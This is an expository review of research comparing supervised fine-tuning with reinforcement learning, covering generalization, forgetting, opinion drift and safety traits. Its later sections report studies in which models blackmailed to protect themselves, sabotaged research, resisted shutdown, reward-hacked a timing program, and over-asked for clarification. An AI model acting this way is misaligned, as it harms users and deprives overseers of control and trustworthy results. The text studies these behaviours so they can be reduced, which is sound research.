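*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and images, with SFT. They then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

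One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, a rule given in the prompt. For example, with a king, an 8 and two 3s, the model could answer 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 under the training rule but needed an equation such as (13 − 8 + 3) × 3 under the new one.

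The other task was to follow written walking directions through real streets. The model learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and was then tested on giving them as relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Each task had a text version and an image version. A second set of tests kept the rules the same but changed the images, from black suits to red ones, or from New York to cities around the world.

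| Test on unfamiliar rules or images | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new rule, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, new rule, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Walking, new directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Walking, new directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Walking, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

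Every score rose after reinforcement learning and fell after SFT. The figures for the new walking directions are per-step accuracies, so if mistakes were independent, even a model with 91.8% accuracy would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only a little over 40% of the time.

With images, the models also had to read the cards. Reinforcement learning improved their card reading, even though the reward depended only on the outcome, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT may have fitted the reasoning at the expense of card reading because the demonstrations contained many more reasoning tokens than tokens naming the cards. They ran SFT ten more times on the image version of the card game with different settings, but no run improved the way reinforcement learning did, even under the training rule.

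The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on how many attempts the model was allowed. A checking program gave the model feedback on what was wrong with its answer and let it try again. With ten attempts, reinforcement learning added 5.99 percentage points under the new card rule, compared with 2.15 points with three attempts and 0.48 with one. Much of what generalized in the card game may therefore be the habit of using feedback, which ordinary demonstrations don't teach.

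A model that picked at random from a handful of permitted directions would score higher than 1.3%, so this one was probably still answering with compass points. If so, it failed to follow the instructions but might still have been able to work out directions.

### Was the prompt to blame?

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. As in the earlier study, SFT worked well under the training instructions, but success usually fell to near zero when the names of the moves or the values of the cards changed.

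They then built a fake version of each test, in which the prompt announced new instructions but the scoring still followed the old ones. A model that ignored the new instructions would therefore score well. The Llama model solved 90% of the fake Sokoban puzzles, compared with 92% of the normal ones, and 68% of the fake card problems, compared with 71%. It could still play both games but had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

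The remedy follows from the diagnosis. In each Sokoban demonstration, the researchers replaced the four moves with random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which move. For the cards they varied the values of the jack, queen and king. In separate runs they also used demonstrations that included the reasoning as well as the answer. These are the success rates of the Qwen model, in percent:

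| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, J, Q and K worth 7 | Cards, J, Q and K worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 35 | 61 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 33 | 78 | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 22 | 57 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 58 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
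| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 36 | 93 | 87 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failures on renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles, such as those with two boxes. Demonstrations of reasoning helped with the harder puzzles and also fixed the failures on card values above 10, which varied prompts alone did not. With both changes, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on every test in the table.

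This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused the worst failures. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the SFT models imitated reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on each task that way, then kept only its correct answers as SFT data. The reinforcement learning baseline was also uneven. The Llama version solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, though it beat the best SFT model on five-card problems, 37% to 23%.

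Varying the prompts also makes the test more familiar, because a model that has seen hundreds of invented names for "left" has practiced the skill the test measures. That practice is a reason for developers to vary prompts, since real users phrase things in many ways. Lin, Sang and colleagues limit their claim to games of this kind and leave open whether it extends to creative or open-ended writing.

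### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on several of its own attempts at each problem, while an SFT dataset often contains only one solution per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this explains the difference in generalization between the two methods. They trained base models on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and twelve other tasks, including science questions, planning and questions in other languages.

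For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. The researchers then made two SFT datasets with one correct solution per problem, one written by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other by the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both datasets brought the mathematics scores to about the level of reinforcement learning, but neither matched it on the other tasks. On those tasks, the model trained with reinforcement learning was the better teacher despite being weaker than Qwen3-14B, presumably because its solutions were closer to what the student would have written. A mixture with 70% of its solutions from the weaker teacher did better than either dataset alone.

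Hou and colleagues next increased the number of solutions in the SFT set. Reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts per problem. When the SFT set had as many correct solutions for each problem as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000 in total, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. They then added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total number that reinforcement learning had generated, and SFT matched or slightly outperformed it. They suggest that imitating incorrect attempts helped because many of them contain correct steps before the mistake. With 138,000 attempts, 90% from the weaker teacher and 10% from the stronger one, SFT generalized better than reinforcement learning.

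They attribute the effect of dataset size to rare solution methods. A language model labeled the methods in the solutions and identified 138, a few very common and most rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on the other tasks.

Some of the original gap may come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, while guessing would give about 10%. It probably put its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, and the base model, which scored 9.2%, may sometimes have done the same. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Being able to answer in the requested form on a new kind of question is a real advantage, but it is different from reasoning better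 about science.

Like the Sokoban demonstrations, the data in this study came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to get the best SFT result. The two studies undermine the idea that the SFT loss itself causes memorization, but reinforcement learning still has an important practical use in producing varied solutions that suit the student. Filtering existing data may take less compute, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes this for models that handle images and text.

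These experiments don't settle the question for ordinary assistance. No program can sort 138,000 replies to requests for advice into correct and incorrect ones, and the results of Kirk and colleagues still favor RLHF for open-ended tasks. None of these studies repeated that comparison with SFT data matched in the same way.

### Forgetting

Training can also make a model lose skills it already had, which researchers call forgetting. According to Lin, Sang and colleagues' summary of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when models learned new tasks, and the forgetting came with a larger shift in the model's output probabilities. They describe a similar finding by Huan and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while models trained with SFT often got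 worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning.

The proposed reason is that on-policy training keeps a model near its starting point. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the model writes the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 0.1%. Reinforcement learning will reward the first about 100 times as often, so the model can improve by doing more of what it already does. SFT trains the model on whichever solution the demonstrator chose, even if it is the one the model rarely writes.

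Lin, Sang and colleagues tested whether SFT generalizes better with a penalty on distance from the starting model, measured by changes in either the weights or the output probabilities. Both penalties helped with renamed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and they could slightly lower success on the training task. This suggests that distance from the starting model does not fully explain why SFT fails to generalize.

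Reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting either. InstructGPT's scores on public tests fell during RLHF, where the reward came from people's preferences among open-ended answers. A reward for correct mathematics may disturb other skills less, so results on forgetting may not carry over between the two kinds of reward.

### Which problems a model can solve at all

Accuracy on a single attempt can rise while the range of problems a model is able to solve shrinks. To see both, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the standard estimate is

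$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ randomly chosen attempts are all incorrect. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models 640 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The first was the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was the same model after SFT on another model's reasoning. The third, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

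SFT raised pass@k considerably. Reinforcement learning after SFT did not raise it further, and the model failed completely on more problems than it had after SFT alone. Deng and colleagues describe the usual benefit of reinforcement learning as making the first attempt more reliable. After each stage, the model solved some problems it had never solved before and failed on some it had previously solved.

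The final answers became less varied after SFT and much less varied after reinforcement learning. At each token, however, the SFT models had more plausible continuations than the base model, while the model trained with reinforcement learning did not. A model can evidently work through a problem in many ways and still reach the same answer.

The three models are public releases by different teams, so the comparison lacks the controls of the other experiments. The demonstrations also came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning. SFT brought in solutions from outside, which a model can't get from practicing alone. Human demonstrations or a weaker teacher might not have widened anything, so "SFT widens and reinforcement learning narrows" is too simple a reading of these results.

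With so many attempts, some correct answers could also be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 640 random guesses would include the right one about 47% of the time. But models don't guess at random, and when Deng and colleagues read a sample of the correct answers, they found valid reasoning behind most of them. However, they capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

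### Leaving out the supervised stage

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known model to go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It learned to reason at length and solve difficult mathematics problems, but DeepSeek reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a small round of SFT on readable examples of long reasoning. A few thousand demonstrations can teach a model to write readably, which rewarding correct final answers does not do.

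Chu and colleagues found that their model needed SFT before reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, every run on the card game failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program couldn't extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. SFT made the output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Chu and colleagues see no conflict with DeepSeek's result, because the base models were different.

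The work on other base models partly supports that explanation. Hou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that already tries to answer questions, and it improved at once. But Lin, Sang and colleagues found that a model of the same name rarely earned a reward in Sokoban or the card game until they gave it some SFT. The need for a supervised stage therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Pretraining text contains many mathematics problems but few instructions to report a card game in a particular data format.

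Only ten training steps of SFT were needed, which would be about 1,280 demonstrations at the usual batch size. As with LIMA, a small set taught the model the form of an answer, which mattered here because it let the model collect its first rewards.

### Training for too long before reinforcement learning

If a little SFT helps, a developer might expect more to help further, especially when scores keep rising. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model and a set of mathematics demonstrations. They saved it after a short period of SFT, after a moderate one (two passes through the data) and after an excessive one (32 passes):

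| SFT | Training loss | Entropy per token | Correct on first attempt (MATH-500) | Additional problems solved with several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Excessive | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. With only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.184 would correspond to probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and 0.024 to about 99.6% and 0.4%. After 32 passes, the model had nearly memorized its demonstrations, and its predictions were almost as certain on problems it hadn't seen.

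The last checkpoint has the highest score on the first attempt, which is the usual standard, but with several attempts it solves 27.0% of the problems, compared with 30.5% for the moderately trained checkpoint. Reinforcement learning also improved this excessively trained model much less than the moderately trained one, both on the kinds of task it had trained on and on others.

Two models with the same score can differ as starting points for reinforcement learning. Suppose one model has a 15% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 15% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 15%. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. With eight answers per problem, the first model produces both right and wrong answers on about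 73% of the problems, and it can learn from these. The second model learns nothing because all its answers to a given problem earn the same reward.

Real models are less extreme, and Liu, Liu and colleagues found other symptoms besides a lack of variety. Excessive SFT had moved a small share of the weights very far from their values in the base model. During reinforcement learning, the gradients (the signals that determine each update) were larger than in the moderately trained model, yet the weights moved less and the reward rose less. The researchers call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that training can no longer reshape the model effectively.

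The fix they tested supports this explanation. They averaged the weights of the overtrained models with those of the base model, often in equal parts, and reset the neurons that contributed most to overconfident predictions. The resulting models kept much of what they had learned from SFT, and reinforcement learning worked on them again. On unfamiliar tasks, these models outperformed those that had received a moderate amount of SFT.

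Thirty-two passes is a lot, but InstructGPT's SFT stage used 16. Training for as long as human ratings rise may be right for a model that people will use as it is, but ratings and test scores don't measure how good a starting point a checkpoint is for reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), by Kang and colleagues, addresses this problem, and Liu, Liu and colleagues cite Kang's work for the finding that high SFT scores do not reliably predict performance after reinforcement learning. Without a better measure, a developer may have to run reinforcement learning from several checkpoints and compare the results, which is expensive.

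Later training can't always repair the damage done by SFT. Chu and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint that had received too much SFT, and the model kept using the card values from its training, regardless of the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning restored some of the general ability that SFT had removed, but only from checkpoints within a certain range.

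Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found a similar result for a different skill in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They trained models to answer questions about their own behavior, such as whether a certain change to a prompt would change their answer. They determined the correct answers by running the model several times on the original and changed prompts. They scored each model by how far it beat a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, because a model that rarely changes its answers could otherwise do well by always saying "no".

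Reinforcement learning improved the average score in all three model families tested, and training on one type of question often helped with others. SFT on the same data did not reliably help with other types. Performance collapsed on types of question that were absent from the training data, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not recover the loss, so reinforcement learning alone was the better choice.

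Unlike the base Llama model that couldn't finish a card game, at least one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was already a fully trained assistant, so SFT had no basic format left to teach it. The reward also included a bonus for answers that a program could read, which covered the remaining details of format. In such cases, a supervised stage that adds little and narrows the model's behavior can leave reinforcement learning with a worse starting point than no supervised stage.

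## Comparisons of values and safety behavior by stage

A program cannot check an opinion about immigration the way it can check a card game. To find out which training stage gives a model its opinions, researchers have to save the model at many points during training, ask it the same questions each time and classify its answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for SFT and three methods of preference optimization in *Value Drifts*.

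### Opinions before and after preference training

The researchers drew their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They rephrased the prompts as questions, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

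Bhatia and colleagues average the estimates into three numbers per topic and treat these as the model's value on that topic. "Value" here means a position on a public controversy, so the measure doesn't cover honesty or the handling of dangerous requests. Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that number comes close to its highest or lowest point.

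The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, whose examples came from text-davinci-003. SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change happened in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

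The datasets differ in the same way. Among examples on the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to answer and the rest were balanced discussions.

The researchers then trained the SFT-only models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift". These are their figures for UltraFeedback:

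| Change in probability | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Only some of these changes are "minimal". SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, nearly twice the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the paper counts as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. Neutrality also fell in all nine comparisons. A safer conclusion is that preference training on these datasets moved opinions less than SFT on WildChat did.

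Part of that difference may come from the amount of training. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples, while the preference data had about 61,000 pairs. The SFT learning rate was twice the rate for DPO and 40 times the rate for PPO and SimPO.

### Preference pairs that take sides

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to the preference data, where the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. This is consistent with the formula for the ideal result of RLHF. If supporting and opposing answers earn the same rewards, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as SFT set it.

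To test this explanation, they built a dataset in which the answers disagreed. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer in favor of a position and one against it. Some training runs treated the supporting answer as the preferred one, and others the opposing answer. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred position changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

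| Topic and preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Under DPO, these pairs changed the model's opinions more than SFT had. According to the paper, DPO strengthens positions the SFT-only model already favors but moves it only partway toward positions it rarely takes. That may be true of immigration but is wrong for abortion, where the probability of opposing abortion rose by 0.90 and so must have gone from at most 0.10 to at least 0.90.

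The paper also concludes that PPO largely preserves the opinions learned in SFT, and credits the KL penalty. Its results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca contradict this. When the preferred answers were the opposing ones, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54 and opposition to immigration by 0.37. It moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. (The paper prints identical magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, probably because of a copying error, so these figures may belong to only one of them.)

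The experiments also do not rank the three methods reliably, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. The penalty strength, $\beta$, matters too. In DPO, as in RLHF, a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to the reference model. For the preferred answer to have a 90% chance of winning a comparison, $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios must be about 2.2, so the difference must be about 22 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 4.4 at $\beta=0.5$. Bhatia and colleagues describe the opposite effect of $\beta$ in DPO, which conflicts with the loss function in their paper.

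The experiments show that SFT's influence on opinions can last through preference training when the preference data contain little about those opinions, but they don't show that it lasts when the data favor one side.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with commercial models in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied SFT with Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the released models on four groups of tests:

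- Single prompts that posed moral dilemmas. Another model judged whether Gemini made the wrong choice and whether it recognized that it was in a test.
- Harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. These measured unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.
- A programming task that asked the model to make an algorithm run faster. A rater checked whether it cheated instead.
- A random sample of 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's service for trying out its models. Automatic raters looked for the same kinds of behavior, probably with many false alarms.

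The SFT-only and released models scored similarly in all four groups, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. The post is an informal research update, and the team doesn't extend the claim to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

The scores may be similar because reinforcement learning generally leaves these traits unchanged, or because it changes traits that the tests don't measure. One reader of the Google DeepMind post on the forum LessWrong suggested that Google's safety training with reinforcement learning might be ineffective, in which case the result would be little evidence of what the method can do elsewhere. Another asked how the models scored before SFT. The comparison doesn't include those scores, so it can't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed.

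A third reader asked what counted as SFT, and whether it included training on the outputs of another version of the model. If it did, Gemini, like the SFT-only Tülu 3 models, could have picked up effects of later training by imitating its teacher model. Further reinforcement learning might then change little, even if the traits originally came from reinforcement learning.

Imitation is an inexpensive way to pass on such effects. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, copying the abilities a model gained from reinforcement learning into its original base model costs far less than the reinforcement learning did. The practice is also common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that post-training for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, relied on a large teacher that had already been through post-training, though Google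 may train its Gemini models differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT demonstrations that often came from the developer's older checkpoints. They included small sets for each principle that the developer later trained with reinforcement learning, so both stages taught the same principles.

*Value Drifts* has the same problem, because both of its SFT datasets consist of answers from OpenAI models. Alpaca's supportive tone could come from text-davinci-003's preference training.

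### Changing the teacher

In a follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda varied the teacher directly. They studied three unwanted traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and often used blackmail to protect itself in an artificial test.

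One experiment used 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data with four sets of answers: Olmo's original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The Gemini 3 Flash base model was then fine-tuned separately on each set. With Gemini's answers, the model still doubted the date and still blackmailed. With Olmo's answers, these traits mostly disappeared. The base model and prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers.

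Students generally showed more of a trait when their teachers had more of it, but not to the same degree. They doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often. Distress, though, depended little on the teacher and fell when the prompts changed.

The researchers next looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and in 540 one of them involved role-play. They trained on mixtures that treated these prompts differently from the rest:

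| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Trait appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Trait disappears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Trait remains |

This pattern held for doubts about the date when the selected prompts contained dates, and for blackmail when they involved role-play. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with dramatic scenarios. Other small subsets also affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts about possibly harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, raised it.

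Filtering, an obvious way to remove an unwanted trait, had almost no effect here. Dropping the 734 prompts with dates leaves the model with no examples of how to respond to a date, so it has to generalize from Gemini's other 9,266 answers. Replacing the answers to those prompts instead gives it 734 examples of accepting the date.

The persona selection model is one proposed explanation for why the trait appears in the other answers. On this view, a base model can imitate many characters, and SFT in effect selects the assistant character that would have produced all of the training data. The model then also takes on traits of that character that don't appear in the data.

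A simplified calculation shows why replacing answers would work better than removing them. Suppose there are only two possible characters, one that doubts dates and one that doesn't, and the doubter is 1% more likely than the other character to give each of the 9,266 remaining answers. Together, those answers favor the doubter by a factor of about $10^{40}$, so removing the other 734 doesn't change the conclusion. But if 734 new answers replace them, and the doubter is half as likely as the other character to give each one, the new answers favor the other character by a factor of about $10^{221}$ and reverse the conclusion.

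The experiments support this picture only in part. In the calculation, the model switches suddenly from one character to the other as the mixture changes. But when the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, doubts about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They count the smooth rise as mild evidence for explanations of this kind, because it suggests that the trait depends on something that builds up across many examples. They also point out that the three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single switch between being "Gemini" and not being "Gemini" can't fully explain the results. It is also possible that the filter simply missed mild forms of the trait in the other answers.

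Olmo's low blackmail rate partly reflects limited ability, because it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. Limited ability explains less about the Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others and was the least likely to use it once it had.

Developers can change a model's traits more by choosing a different teacher than by deleting bad examples. Google DeepMind adds that once a teacher has a desired trait, perhaps from reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on through SFT. This makes the earlier Gemini result harder to interpret, because a model can get its traits from SFT even if they first arose at a different stage of its teacher's training.

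### Reasons in the demonstrations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked on what to put in training answers after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional tests. Most of the safety training for those models had used ordinary conversations, while the tests had the model work by itself with email and other tools. The team concluded that the model had no suitable training for such situations and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, including those in science fiction.

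Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. The average misbehavior rate across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript, but it discussed its reasons more often. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

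In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment. Because the advice differs so much from the tests, the improvement is less likely to be specific to them.

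These results favor giving reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. The most important step in the advice dataset was a final rewrite of each answer to fit the constitution, which can improve the advice as well as the explanation. Without this rewrite, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a behavior simple enough to separate the two. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas:

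| Training answers | Boxed answers to non-mathematics questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed result only | 10.3% |
| Boxed result, preceded by a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed result, preceded by "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The neutral sentence said only that the question was one of a larger set, and De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why it helped so much. With other filler sentences, the model boxed between 21.5% and 62.5% of its answers, so sentences with no relevant content produced between 13% and 62% of the improvement. The stated reason worked best, but experiments that only compare examples that have no added sentence with examples that include the reason will exaggerate the effect of the explanation.

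Models were also trained on two more complicated traits, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. Both became stronger when the reasons given for them were more explicit. Reasons evidently make a trait generalize whether or not it is desirable.

Training the student model on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 produced stronger traits than training it on answers it had rewritten itself, but also lowered its scores on difficult science questions more. In a separate experiment with a larger Qwen3 model, mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated requests recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the desired behavior. Adding those answers only afterwards weakened the behavior.

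### Teaching the principles before the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be consistent with more than one reason. For example, a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things or American things, or just like cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama 3.1 base model on different sets of documents, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. Both copies then received SFT on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

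The same method reduced misbehavior in tests where a model working as an email agent learns that it may be replaced. The documents explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. These are the rates of harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

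With enough demonstrations, the difference can disappear. As the number of demonstrations for Qwen3-32B rose to as many as 80,000, those that included reasoning eventually worked as well alone as with the documents, with both approaches close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, though a harder test might still show a difference. Identical SFT also taught different values depending on the model's earlier training documents, which makes it harder to attribute a model's values to SFT.

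In another update, Google DeepMind applied these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on demonstrations gave the model the desired traits even in situations unlike those in training. Documents were harder to use because the model learned to name the traits before it reliably showed them, and for weeks the documents also caused severe losses of ability. The team also tried a variant of DPO in place of SFT, but the results were only sometimes slightly better, and the team judged the variant not worth the extra difficulty.

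Small patterns in the demonstrations could also produce unwanted habits. The team wrote examples in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests, and each example was reasonable by itself. The trained model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Evidence that later stages change safety behavior

Later training stages lowered Tülu 3's safety scores but made Constitutional AI's models more harmless, so reinforcement learning can affect safety more than the Gemini comparison might suggest. Whether safety improves or declines seems to depend on what the later stage rewards.

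Kutasov and colleagues also found improvement during reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one with ordinary SFT and three also trained on documents about the constitution, then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, but the ordinary version improved too. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests to the training conversations. Misbehavior in the tests then fell faster during reinforcement learning.

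The team takes this as evidence that training had left gaps rather than taught Claude 4 to misbehave. The experiment supports that view for the tasks it used, which all rewarded harmlessness. Other rewards, such as those for finishing a programming task, might still encourage misbehavior.

Such rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by interfering with the program that measures its speed. SFT on fixed demonstrations teaches reward hacking most directly if the demonstrations include it. Reinforcement learning can produce it without any example, because the model tries many approaches and training reinforces whatever scores well. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom de la Fuente and Conmy cite, report that reward hacking led to broader misalignment in the kind of reinforcement learning used for commercial models.

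That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Gemini comparison, where the SFT-only and released models cheated at similar rates on the programming task. Gemini's later training may not have rewarded cheating, or its demonstrations may have come from a model that had already learned to cheat. Only a comparison using demonstrations from people, or from a model never trained on rewards, could distinguish between these explanations.

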